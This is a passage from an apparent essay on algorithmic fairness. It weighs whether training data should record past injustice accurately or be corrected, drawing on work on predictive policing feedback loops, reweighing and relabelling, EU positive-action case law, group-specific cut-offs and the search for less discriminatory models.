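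Their other medical example is a hospital programme with about 1,000 places for patients with complex needs. Enrolling the patients most likely to incur high costs would admit 205 Black patients. Black patients in these data are more likely than white patients to incur high costs, so enforcing equal opportunity means setting a higher threshold for them, which reduces the number admitted to 113. The programme would also reach slightly fewer high-cost patients overall, 747 instead of 758.

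This result depends on the group. Among women aged 25 to 34, Black patients have lower costs than white patients, and enforcing parity would admit more of them. Cost is also a poor measure of need. Black patients are considerably more likely to have several chronic conditions than white patients with the same expected costs, probably because they have worse access to care. Even with perfectly accurate cost data, they would get too little help, so a developer who wants data that match the world must first choose the right measure.

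Case B supports this argument less than the medical examples do, because in Case B women have the lower base rate of something desirable, the licence. If the firm put forward 240 men and 160 women, at least 60 of the women would lack the licence and at least 60 licensed men would be left out. This would do real harm, but mostly to the firm and the men. The unlicensed women would lose some time on applications that could not succeed, which is much less harmful than unnecessary detention or a missed diagnosis.

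Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend estimating risk as accurately as possible and then setting policy separately, without claiming that one threshold suits every decision. A 20% chance that a defendant will commit a violent crime does not determine whether a judge should detain him, and a legislature might reasonably set a higher threshold for single parents because detaining them harms society more. They also acknowledge that using sex or race in a score can reduce public trust and that the law sometimes forbids it. For the firm, their approach would mean keeping the estimates accurate and then deciding openly whether to do anything about the shortage of licensed women.

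### Disparities as evidence

Accurate records of a disparity can also help prove an injustice. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company's rule that employees needed a high-school diploma to be eligible for promotion. The rule excluded many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job, so the Court held it illegal whatever the company's motive. The case established the American doctrine of disparate impact, and claims under that doctrine need figures that show the gap. If someone had adjusted the company's records so that equal shares of Black and white employees held diplomas, the rule would have looked harmless.

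In Case B, the difference between 50% and 25% is evidence that the schools' old rule still does harm. A legislator who wanted to fund training for women would cite it. The reweighed file shows 40% for both sexes, so anyone who relied on it would conclude that there was nothing to remedy.

Corbett-Davies and Goel come close to this argument when they discuss violent crime in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They accept that past social and economic discrimination contributes to differences in reoffending. But they think it is misleading to call training data unfair for accurately recording an existing pattern, and they leave reducing the difference to policymakers.

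This is a good reason not to destroy or overwrite the original file, but it doesn't rule out training on an altered copy. The firm could keep the true records for auditors and courts and reweight a copy to train its software. The objection still has some force if the copy circulates without an explanation, or if people take the model's scores as facts about applicants, a concern similar to the US government's argument that AI outputs should be "truthful". Accurate evidence can also help the other side, as mortality figures helped American life insurers in the 1880s.

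### Records that steer the next records

The argument so far assumes that data do not change the world they describe. Predictive policing is the standard counterexample. Police departments use software to forecast where crime will occur, send officers there, and add what the officers find to the records used for the next forecast.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what this could do in Oakland, California. They needed an estimate of crime that did not come from the police, so they chose drug use, which a 2011 national health survey asks people about directly. They combined the survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics to estimate the number of drug users in each square on a map of the city. The estimates were fairly even after allowing for population density. In police records for 2010, however, two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income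 neighbourhoods had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them.

Next, they ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of such software, on the city's drug-crime records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it marked each square for extra patrols. It mostly chose places already over-represented in the police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes, not race.

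Lum and Isaac assumed in that run that extra patrols don't change how much crime the police discover. In a second simulation, they added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent officers and fed the new totals back into it. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already chosen. They think such software predicts future policing rather than future crime.

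The study has limits. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, pointed out that the study did not use any of PredPol's actual predictions. PredPol does not forecast drug crime, the 20% was an assumption, and people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum answered several of these points in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She and Isaac had picked drug crime because an independent measure of it existed. About 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. More importantly, the feedback result does not depend on the survey estimates, because even a representative file will become unrepresentative if patrols affect what the police record.

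*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved a stronger version of this. In its simplest model, one officer covers two areas and visits one each day. The chance of visiting an area equals its share of the crimes recorded so far, and the officer discovers crime there at the true rate. The officer is not prejudiced and every record is accurate. Suppose the rates are 10% and 11% and both areas start with the same number of records. The probability that the next record comes from the second area is 11/21, or about 52%, which is also the share of patrols it ought to get. But each new record from that area makes another visit there more likely, and each visit can produce another record, so in the long run all the patrols go there.

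The same thing happened in a simulation of two real Oakland districts, where the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them. Including crimes that residents reported weakened the effect but did not remove it.

### Whether this is only a measurement error

A defender of accurate data can accept these findings and still think training data should match the world. Corbett-Davies and Goel call the policing loop a particularly harmful form of label bias, because recorded crime is a skewed measure of actual crime. One could equally call it sampling bias, since crimes in places without patrols are less likely to be recorded. Either way, the data don't match the world, so anyone who holds this view has good reason to correct them.

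Ensign and colleagues propose correcting crime data for how often police patrol each area. If one of two areas receives 90% of the patrols, the police should discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in the other area. An equivalent method is to give each record less weight the more often officers visit the area, as survey statisticians do for oversampled groups. With this correction, the simulated patrols settled close to the true crime rates. However, Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail unless officers and residents record crime at the true rate in every area, and there is plenty of evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

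That reply also applies to many hiring systems. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes the same loop in hiring tools that learn from past data. In Case A, the loop would add false labels to the file each year, and a supporter of accurate data would correct them.

The reply covers less in Case B. Any employer can check whether an applicant holds a licence, so the firm's file could be correct every year and still help to maintain the gap. Suppose again that the software has to estimate from other columns who is licensed. It gives women lower scores because fewer of them are licensed, so some licensed women miss out. The licence is then worth less to a woman than to a man, and fewer women have reason to spend years training for it. Next year's file would record the resulting gap accurately, with no measurement error to repair. Adding a licence column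 would break this loop but would not help the women whom the schools had turned away.

Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise that decisions can change the population in this way. They cite a theoretical model by Hu and Chen (2018) in which employers apply different hiring thresholds to different groups. The thresholds encourage members of the under-represented group to invest in education and training, until the groups are similar enough for a single threshold to work. A defender of accurate data can support such a policy, because it changes the decision rule without changing the records. But EU law limits how far employers can favour an under-represented sex, so the firm might not be allowed to adopt it. Supporting the policy also means accepting that accurate data are not enough in Case B.

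## The case for correcting data that carry past injustice

The opposing view is that a developer should correct training data that carry the effects of past injustice, even when every record is accurate. Both sides would correct the 100 wrong rejections in Case A, so they disagree mainly about Case B, where the schools' old rule left fewer women with a licence. Supporters of correction often argue from examples like Case A, but their reasons don't always apply to Case B.

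### How a model inherits earlier decisions

*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) explains to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law how an employer can discriminate through software without meaning to. For example, if managers gave disabled workers poor ratings for good work, a program trained on those ratings learns to predict poor performance for similar people. The developer must also define a "good" employee before training starts, and reasonable definitions can differ in how they affect protected groups.

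St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that reproduced its staff's past choices. In 1988 the UK's Commission for Racial Equality found that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European names.

Some models discriminate because they are inaccurate, and others because they correctly detect that a trait employers want is more common in some groups. Barocas and Selbst call the second kind "too good". Evolv, a company that predicted how soon workers would quit, found that distance from home to work was one of the best predictors, but left it out because housing segregation ties distance to race. American disparate impact law is more effective against inaccurate models, since a court may well accept an accurate model of a job-related trait. Meding cites the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who similarly distinguishes "biased training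 data" from "unequal ground truth". Case A is an example of the first, and Case B of the second.

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) connect the difficulty to a tension between two theories of discrimination law. Under anticlassification, the law should stop decision-makers from sorting people by race or sex. Under antisubordination, it should undo the lower standing of groups that society has held back. Managers who mark women down violate both principles. A firm that simply hires licence holders doesn't sort anyone by sex, so only antisubordination gives a reason to change its data.

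Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that the way people are connected and compared can produce inequality even when every record is accurate. Social networks, for example, tend to suggest contacts who are already popular or similar to the user. This makes members of minority groups less visible and divides the network further, and the next suggestions are based on that more divided network. Ferrara proposes changing how opportunities reach people, rather than only adjusting a model's final outputs.

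### Measures that take the record as the truth

In 2020 the pandemic stopped A-level exams in England, and the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise pupils' grades. It fitted the grades to each school's past results, so a strong pupil at a school with a weak record could get a lower grade than she deserved. Poorer pupils and those from ethnic minorities lost out disproportionately. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, point out that the algorithm had worked as designed. After a public outcry, pupils received grades based on their teachers' predictions, but this did not address why some schools had done worse in the past.

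Wachter and colleagues propose a test for a weakness they think many fairness measures share. The test is based on a perfect classifier, a model that reproduces every label in the data. A measure is "bias preserving" if such a model always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" if the model can fail it.

A perfect classifier trained on the firm's file would select 300 men and 100 women. Its selections would match the "hired" column exactly for both sexes, so it would pass every measure that compares error rates. It would fail demographic parity because it would select 50% of the men but only 25% of the women.

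| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Share of people with a positive label whom the model selects | Preserving |
| Equalised odds | The same, plus the share of people with a negative label whom it selects | Preserving |
| Predictive parity | Share of selected people who have a positive label | Preserving |
| Calibration | Share of people with a positive label at each score | Preserving |
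| Demographic parity | Selection rate | Transforming |
| Conditional demographic parity | Selection rate among people who are alike in a chosen respect, such as salary | Transforming |
| Counterfactual fairness | The decision about a person, had that person's sex or race been different | Transforming |

Of 20 measures listed in a 2018 review, Wachter and colleagues class 13 as bias preserving.

The test shows how an audit of Case A could go wrong. An auditor who doesn't know which rejected women were qualified may apply equal opportunity to the "hired" column instead. The model gets a perfect score because it selects every man and woman with a positive label. The fault here lies in the labels, and if someone corrected them by reviewing the old applications, equal opportunity would reveal the discrimination, even though it is a "preserving" measure.

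### The argument from EU law

Wachter and colleagues connect their two types of measure to two ideas of equality. Formal equality means treating like cases alike. Substantive equality also accounts for people's unequal starting positions. President Lyndon Johnson expressed this idea in 1965 when he said it isn't fair to free someone who has spent years in chains, bring him to the starting line and tell him to compete. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims at substantive equality. Their main evidence is the ban on indirect discrimination, which can apply to a minimum height requirement that excludes more women than men.

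They then imagine a rejected applicant who takes an employer to court. An accurate model trained on past decisions will usually repeat past disparities. In a field with a known history of inequality, they argue, the applicant could use that history to establish a presumption of discrimination. The employer would then have to justify its model, which requires showing that no less harmful means would achieve its aim. A bias-transforming measure is arguably less harmful, so an employer that chose a bias-preserving one could lose.

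This is a forecast of how courts might reason, and the paper limits it in several ways. It treats bias-preserving measures as useful for testing and as lawful, though riskier, for making decisions. A report by HeiCAD, a German university centre for AI, on a talk by Mittelstadt makes the stronger claim that most current tests are incompatible with EU non-discrimination law. The paper also accepts bias-preserving measures where the true labels are exactly known, as with a biopsy result, or where a disparity already has a legal justification. Whether someone holds a licence is about as exactly known as a biopsy result, so if the job needs the licence, Case B seems to fall within these exceptions.

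Wachter and colleagues recommend conditional demographic disparity, which tests for conditional demographic parity by checking whether a gap remains after accounting for a chosen factor. If the firm in Case B chooses the licence, the gap disappears, because it hired every licensed man and every licensed woman. In this file, holding a licence and having the label "hired" are the same thing, so the transforming measure gives the same answer as equalised odds, a preserving one. But with the transforming measure, somebody had to name the licence as the deciding factor and defend that choice. Wachter and colleagues regard this as the main benefit, since it raises the question of whether the job needs the licence.

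A law's aim also doesn't settle what a developer must do. According to Wachter and colleagues, legal scholars broadly agree that EU discrimination law pursues substantive equality but disagree about what that means in practice. Courts have set out specific active duties in only a few areas, such as reasonable accommodation for disabled people. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) agrees that ignoring sex or race does not produce substantive equality, but concludes that neither the law nor fairness techniques currently solve the problem of social bias.

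### How correction works

The best-known corrections come from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. In their reweighing method, the weight of a row is

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

where P means a share of all rows. The top of the fraction is the share one would expect if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is the actual share. Men make up 60% of the firm's file and hired people 40%, so one would expect 24% of the rows to be hired men. The actual figure is 30%, and 0.24 divided by 0.30 gives a weight of 0.8.

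| | Rows | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 300 | 24% | 30% | 0.8 | 240 |
| Rejected men | 300 | 36% | 30% | 1.2 | 360 |
| Hired women | 100 | 16% | 10% | 1.6 | 160 |
| Rejected women | 300 | 24% | 30% | 0.8 | 240 |

These weights bring the hiring rate to 40% for both sexes. The total number of rows, the share of women and the overall hiring rate stay the same.

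When a training program can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some rows and discard others until each of the four groups reaches its weighted size. A developer could also add synthetic records of hired women.

Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call "massaging", changes the recorded outcomes. To equalise hiring rates, the number of changes in each direction must be the gap in rates times the number of men times the number of women, divided by the total number of applicants. For the firm, that is 0.25 × 600 × 400 / 1,000, or 60. A model trained on the original data ranks the applicants, and the developer then marks the 60 highest-ranked rejected women as hired and the 60 lowest-ranked hired men as rejected.

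Kamiran and Calders tried these methods on American census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. A standard model predicted a high income for men more often than for women, by 16.5 percentage points. Deleting the column for sex left the gap slightly larger, at 16.7 points. Duplicating and discarding borderline cases cut the gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

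They also proved how much accuracy a perfect classifier must lose when the gap is reduced. If the total number of people selected stays the same, the loss is twice the product of the share of men, the share of women and the reduction in the gap. Closing the firm's gap would lower accuracy by 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 25, or 12 percentage points. If the total may rise, selecting 100 more women closes the gap with the smallest loss, 10 points.

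Those accuracy losses are measured against the original labels, which may be wrong. In Case A, a model that selected exactly the 500 qualified applicants would make no mistakes, yet its measured accuracy would be only 90% because 100 of those applicants were unjustly rejected in the original data. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process. In Case B the labels are correct, so the lost accuracy reflects real errors.

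### Towards the truth or away from it

*Pre-processing Algorithms*, a teaching text on fairness methods, describes relabelling as an attempt to reduce historical bias. But in Kamiran and Calders's employment example, companies systematically favour white men for senior posts, which is closer to Case A. The formulas are the same for either kind of bias, but their effects differ.

In Case A, reweighing makes the file more accurate but doesn't fully correct it. Half of each group was qualified, but the reweighed file shows 40% for both. Suppose that the managers turned away half of all qualified women, whatever their other features, and that a model can infer sex from the remaining columns. An ideal model trained on the original file would give a man with an 80% chance of being qualified a score of 80%, and a woman with the same chance only 40%. After reweighing, he would score 73% and she would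 score 57%. She would still rank too low, but the gap would shrink from 40 points to 16.

Reweighing also doesn't identify the women the managers misjudged. It gives more weight to the women they favoured. If the managers had rejected qualified women who had taken career breaks, the model would still score applicants with career breaks lower. Relabelling also relies on a ranking derived from the same biased decisions, and in Case A it would mark 60 qualified men as rejected. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, warns that relabelling requires the truth or expert knowledge to separate real outcomes from discriminatory ones. A firm with that knowledge should correct the 100 wrong labels individually and leave the men's labels unchanged.

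Ferrara's thesis describes another way to recover the truth when people rank candidates by comparing them in pairs. The method estimates how far each evaluator favours or penalises a group, and removes that effect from the ranking. If the firm had recorded which manager preferred which applicant, it could try something similar. This would work best if some managers were more prejudiced than others. If they all marked women down equally, their comparisons could look the same as if women were less qualified.

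In Case B there is no hidden truth to recover. Reweighing can rank a woman above a man who is more likely to hold the licence, which defenders of accurate data object to. Ferrara favours correcting bias but also warns that altering training data can destroy legitimate patterns, and that these methods often come with no firm guarantee of how much accuracy will be lost. The case for correction here has to rest on the claim that the data should describe a fairer world than the present one.

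### Which fairer world

That claim depends on what the fairer world would have looked like, and there are several possibilities. Kamiran and Calders keep the overall rate fixed because many decision-makers, such as universities and banks, have a limited number of places or loans to offer. In Case B, this gives 240 licensed men and 160 licensed women, as would have happened if the schools had shared a fixed number of places fairly between the men and women in the file. If the schools had expanded to admit women, there would still be 300 licensed men, but 200 licensed women. More women might also have applied to the firm, in which case even the 400 rows for women are too few. The file doesn't show which of these would have happened.

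Wachter and colleagues accept that no single "debiased" state exists, so they prefer the word "transforming". *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) similarly argues that choosing any fairness measure means deciding what should be equal, and that EU discrimination law does not supply an explicit rule for that decision.

In practice the developer often decides, perhaps by accepting a software package's default setting. Wachter and colleagues want courts and legislators to have the final word. Until then, they want developers to publish the results for each group and the factors they accounted for, so that regulators and the people affected can dispute them. They admit that a developer could choose the factors that make its system look best. Publication would help with this only if someone with enough time and expertise reads the figures.

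Supporters of correction reply that leaving the data alone is also a choice. A firm that trains on its original file chooses to accept the results of the schools' rule, usually without discussion. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, sees an advantage in having to turn a goal into a formula, because this can reveal the beliefs and values behind a project.

This is a good answer to anyone who calls the original file neutral, but it doesn't put the two files on an equal footing. Anyone with access to the licensing register can check whether the firm's file is accurate, but nobody can check how many women would have held a licence if the schools had admitted them. A developer who corrects the file needs to explain both why it made a change and why it chose a change of that size.

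### Whether correction helps the people it favours

Correction can also harm the people it is meant to help. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a bank that enforces demographic parity in lending. Past injustice has left some groups with lower salaries, so the bank could lend to people who can't repay, and more of them would go bankrupt. A firm that put an unlicensed woman into a licensed post would be setting her up to fail, because the schools had refused to train her for the work.

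They reply that the purpose is to find better criteria, which needn't mean giving jobs to people who can't do them. A model that gives less weight to career breaks may judge women's ability more accurately. They also cite evidence that people with criminal records are more diligent than others in some jobs, such as customer service, although most employers reject them. A firm that compared selection rates might notice that it was losing good workers. This reply is convincing where the old criterion measured ability badly, but it doesn't help where the criterion is sound and injustice has left some people unable to meet it.

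The harm from correction also depends on the stage of the decision. If the firm's software only draws up a shortlist and a recruiter then checks each person's licence, correction does little harm to an unlicensed woman and can get a licensed woman an interview she would otherwise have missed. Some licensed men may lose their interviews unless the firm lengthens the list. Correction would do much more harm if the software made the final decision about who was fit to do the work.

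Cofone, a legal scholar, defends altering training data on practical grounds. He argues that hiding protected characteristics from an algorithm doesn't work and that passively allowing them leaves the discrimination in place, so the law should use existing techniques to modify the data and prevent unequal outcomes. His argument supports taking some action more strongly than it supports altering the data in Case B, where the firm could also drop an unnecessary requirement or pay for training.

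### What EU law on positive action permits

Positive action means giving an advantage to members of an under-represented or disadvantaged group. Wachter and colleagues distinguish it from their own proposal, which is to use selection procedures that take past inequality into account. Their example of positive action is recruiting equal numbers of Catholic and Protestant police officers in Northern Ireland, which changed the outcome directly. The distinction holds in Case A, where a correction removes a penalty that women should never have faced. But in Case B, reweighing gives women an advantage over men who are more likely to hold the licence, so the limits on positive action become relevant.

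The Court of Justice set those limits in disputes over public jobs. *Kalanke* (1995) concerned a rule in the German city-state of Bremen that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men in grades where women were under-represented. The Court held that this went too far because the law then in force allowed measures to promote equal opportunity, whereas Bremen had guaranteed a result. That reasoning makes it harder to justify equal selection rates by the aims of EU law alone.

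*Marschall* (1997) concerned a similar rule in North Rhine-Westphalia, but this one made an exception when reasons specific to a male candidate tipped the balance in his favour. The Court accepted the rule on condition that the employer assessed every candidate individually and did not apply criteria that discriminated against women. It reasoned that equally qualified men and women do not necessarily have equal chances, because prejudices and stereotypes still favour men.

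Since 1999, an amendment to the EU treaties has expressly allowed member states to provide "specific advantages" for the under-represented sex in working life. A private firm would still need to check what its national law allows. The amendment also has limits. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to prefer a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man, unless the difference in their qualifications was very large.

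None of these judgments concerned training data, so it is unclear whether a court would treat reweighing as positive action. If the court looked at the resulting ranking, the firm in Case B would have trouble defending it. *Kalanke* and *Marschall* dealt with equally qualified candidates, while reweighing can rank a woman above a man who is more likely to be qualified. A fixed formula also leaves no room for individual assessment. The firm could reduce the risk by using the scores only to make a shortlist and having a person assess everyone on it. American law is even stricter about corrections that take race into account.

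The Court has been more lenient about preferences in training. In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted a rule in the German state of Hesse that reserved at least half of certain public training places for women, in occupations where they were under-represented. Men could train for the same occupations elsewhere, and could take reserved places if too few women applied. The firm would probably find it easier to defend a paid course leading to the licence, with places set aside for women, than to defend altered data. The course would also increase the number of women with the licence, and later records could show this without correction.

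## The case that one need not choose

Some researchers deny that developers must choose between data that match the world and fair results. One argument is that representative data need not copy a population's proportions. Another is that a firm can keep its data accurate and adjust its decisions instead. It could also train many equally accurate models and use the one with the smallest gap between groups. Each idea helps in some of the firm's three cases, but none works well in Case B.

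### Representative for a purpose

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard conclude that a sample can only be good enough for a stated aim, not representative in general. This fits Article 10(3) of the AI Act, which ties representativeness to a system's intended purpose. If the aim is a model that works for everyone, a small group may make up a much larger share of the dataset than of the population. For example, an American health survey they mention oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and adults under 25 and corrected for this with weights.

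They also measured what a developer gains and loses by using training data that doesn't mirror the population. Using census data on 195,665 Californians, they trained models to predict income from features such as age, education and working hours. They trained one model on a miniature that matched the state's mix of age, sex and race, and another on a coverage sample of the same size, which favoured people with unusual combinations of features. On Californians who were in neither sample, the coverage model's average squared error was 5% higher. But the gap between its predictions for white people and for Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the data, was about a third smaller. The smaller gap alone could mean that the model failed to capture a real difference in income, but the gap also shrank when they compared people with the same actual income.

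The coverage model also did better outside California, in 41 of the 50 places tested (49 states and Puerto Rico). But the method finds members of a small group only if they stand out in the data. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a study of image collections in which sampling for variety did not reliably improve the balance of men and women.

This approach resolves Case C, where most of the women's applications are missing. The firm could restore those 360 rows and also add women's applications from a later round until the file had as many women as men. Half of each group is qualified, so adding women at random would give the model more data without changing any rate in the file.

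In Case B, extra rows might help the model tell which women are licensed, but the gap would remain. Doubling the number of women to 800 would also lower the share of licence holders in the whole file from 40% to 36%, so a model that couldn't infer sex would slightly underestimate everyone's chances.

### A separate cut-off for each group

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro leave the data and the model unchanged and adjust only how the firm uses the scores. The firm first trains a model in the usual way. Then, using records with known outcomes, it calculates the share of qualified people in each group who would pass at each possible cut-off. It sets a cut-off for each group so that these shares are equal, choosing the combination that costs it least.

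Suppose that the software in Case B must use other columns to estimate who holds the licence, and that its scores are accurate for both sexes.

| Score (chance of holding the licence) | Men | Licensed men | Women | Licensed women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 250 | 225 | 50 | 45 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 100 | 30 |
| 10% | 150 | 15 | 250 | 25 |
| Total | 600 | 300 | 400 | 100 |

With a single cut-off of 50%, the firm shortlists 75% of the licensed men (225 of 300) but only 45% of the licensed women. If it lowers the cut-off for women to 30%, it shortlists 75 of the 100 licensed women, the same share as for licensed men. The shortlist also gains 70 unlicensed women. It now has 250 men, 90% of them licensed, and 150 women, half of them licensed.

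This meets equal opportunity but not equalised odds, because 8% of unlicensed men pass, compared with 25% of unlicensed women. Equalised odds often requires a lottery for people whose scores fall between two cut-offs, and it limits every group to the accuracy that the model achieves for the group it predicts worst.

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of these rules from about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that makes money on a group of borrowers if at least 82% of them keep up their payments.

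| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cut-off for every race | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Under a single cut-off, Black people who would have repaid found it much harder to qualify than white people who would have repaid. Equal opportunity removes that difference at the lender's expense. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage because the lender can reduce the cost by collecting better information, whereas applicants can do nothing about a poor model. Likewise, if the firm asked applicants about the licence, it could shortlist every licensed man and woman without separate cut-offs.

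The method depends on reliable outcomes, so it fails in Case A, where the "hired" column leaves out the 100 qualified women whom the managers rejected. In Case C the outcomes are right, but only 20 of the women in the file are qualified. An estimate that 75% of qualified women pass would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, too wide for setting a cut-off.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that statistics can't always show what a correction does. In one situation they construct, a lender's best score relies partly on race. In another, it relies only on wealth, which differs by race and determines who repays. The figures for scores, outcomes and race are identical in both, so any test that uses only those figures gives the same result. Yet adjusting the score removes racial profiling in the first situation, while in the second it favours people of one race over equally wealthy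 people of another. They therefore recommend treating a failed test as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

### Why separate cut-offs are legally risky

To apply separate cut-offs, the firm must know each applicant's sex when it decides and let that affect the result. In the example, 200 men with a score of 30% miss the shortlist, while 100 women with the same score make it. Those men have a plausible claim of direct discrimination, even though licensed men and women have equal chances overall. In the EU, the firm would probably have to defend the rule as positive action, and the Court of Justice has been wary of automatic preferences.

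A separate cut-off for each ethnic group would require data on ethnicity for every new decision, which doesn't fit well with the duty in Article 4a of the AI Act to delete such data once the bias is corrected. It is also unclear whether adjusting decisions satisfies Article 10(2)(g), since Article 10(2) as a whole deals with how providers manage their data.

American lenders face a similar restriction. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 35 people who work on or around fair lending, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. Lenders review each feature before it enters a model, and often sort features into red, yellow and green lists. They exclude protected characteristics and obvious proxies for them, so a cut-off that depends openly on race or sex would contradict their procedure.

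*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that loans to women were more profitable than loans to men, which suggests that the company's risk model overestimated the risk of lending to women. Loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other groups, which suggests that the model underestimated their risk. Adding sex and race to the model would correct both errors but would violate US fair lending law. It would also presumably make loans more expensive for Black borrowers, so allowing lenders to use protected characteristics would not always help the groups that the law protects.

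### Choosing among equally accurate models

A developer who trains the same program twice on the same file often gets two different models. Chance affects which rows go into training, the order in which the program reads them and the numbers it starts from. In a 2022 paper on what this means for fairness, Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas use the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of many models that are about equally accurate but treat individuals and groups differently.

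Here are two possible models for Case B, again assuming that the software can't see who holds the licence.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed men selected (of 300) | 300 | 250 |
| Unlicensed men selected (of 300) | 50 | 0 |
| Licensed women selected (of 100) | 50 | 100 |
| Unlicensed women selected (of 300) | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Selection rate for men | 58% | 42% |
| Selection rate for women | 13% | 38% |

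Each model makes 100 mistakes, 50 about men and 50 about women, but the gap in selection rates is 46 percentage points in Model 1 and 4 in Model 2. The firm needs to know people's sex to compare the models in testing, but not to screen new applicants, which avoids the main legal problem with separate cut-offs.

Under American disparate impact law, a firm can lose a case if there was a "less discriminatory alternative", meaning one that would have served its purposes equally well with less effect on a protected group. The non-profit Upturn (2023) argued that developers should have to search for such an alternative before they use a system, because they try many models anyway. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) adds that a developer who hasn't searched is unlikely to have found the model with the smallest gap between groups by chance.

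How much a search can gain depends on how widely real models vary. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained thousands of models on each of three datasets, including one on mortgage applications in New York. The gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. For one type of model on the mortgage data, though, choosing the model with the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about 5%.

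Critics complained that such a search could go on forever, so Hays and colleagues devised a stopping rule. After each new model, the developer calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next one will beat the best so far, and multiplies it by the most that the gap could still shrink. If the best of 101 models has a gap of 10 points, one more model will reduce it by at most 0.73 points on average, with 95% confidence. Once that figure is too small to justify training another model, the developer can stop and show a court the calculation. The actual gains fell much faster than this limit, and after about 60 models, each further one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent.

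These models learned from samples of only 3,000 people. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records or more, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on that much data to vary less. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in medicine, where models with more capacity were more accurate and their predictions differed less. Developers may therefore have less choice among models as models improve. They can widen the search by comparing different types of model as well as retraining one type, as *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes for mortgage lending.

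### Whether the gains hold on new data

A small gap between groups in testing may be luck. To check this, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, drew up to 100 models at a time, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records, and compared it with the average model on another set. On a large American income dataset, the improvement held up, and the gap shrank by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 0.6 to 1.0 for random forests. The random forests also became slightly more useful, but logistic regression became less so. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, they found no significant improvement.

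These gains are far smaller than one might expect from a spread of 20%, partly because a developer would rarely have picked the worst model anyway. The chosen model was often not the best of the group on new data. For random forests on the income data, it was the best only 30% to 37% of the time. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore reject some models that later prove to have smaller gaps, and Laufer and colleagues argue that courts should not punish it for that.

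They also warn that someone who has seen all the data can always construct a rule that looks perfect on it. They would require an alternative to have a smaller gap on new cases, as far as one can reasonably predict. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a formal test of whether limited data support the claim that a better alternative exists. For simple linear models, *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) provides a method that either finds an alternative or shows that none exists within the limits the lender sets. Applied to real consumer finance data, the method showed that models can discriminate unnecessarily.

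In Case C, a search would have the same problem as on the German data. With only 40 women in the file, a single decision changes their selection rate by 2.5 percentage points, so the model with the smallest gap could easily owe that result to chance.

### How far the search can go

Laufer and colleagues calculated the point at which accuracy and equal selection rates must conflict. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of qualified people it selects, minus λ times the share of unqualified people it selects, where λ is the relative cost of selecting the unqualified. A selection with no gap can be at least as useful as the current model only if the current model's usefulness is no higher than

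1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (difference in base rates)

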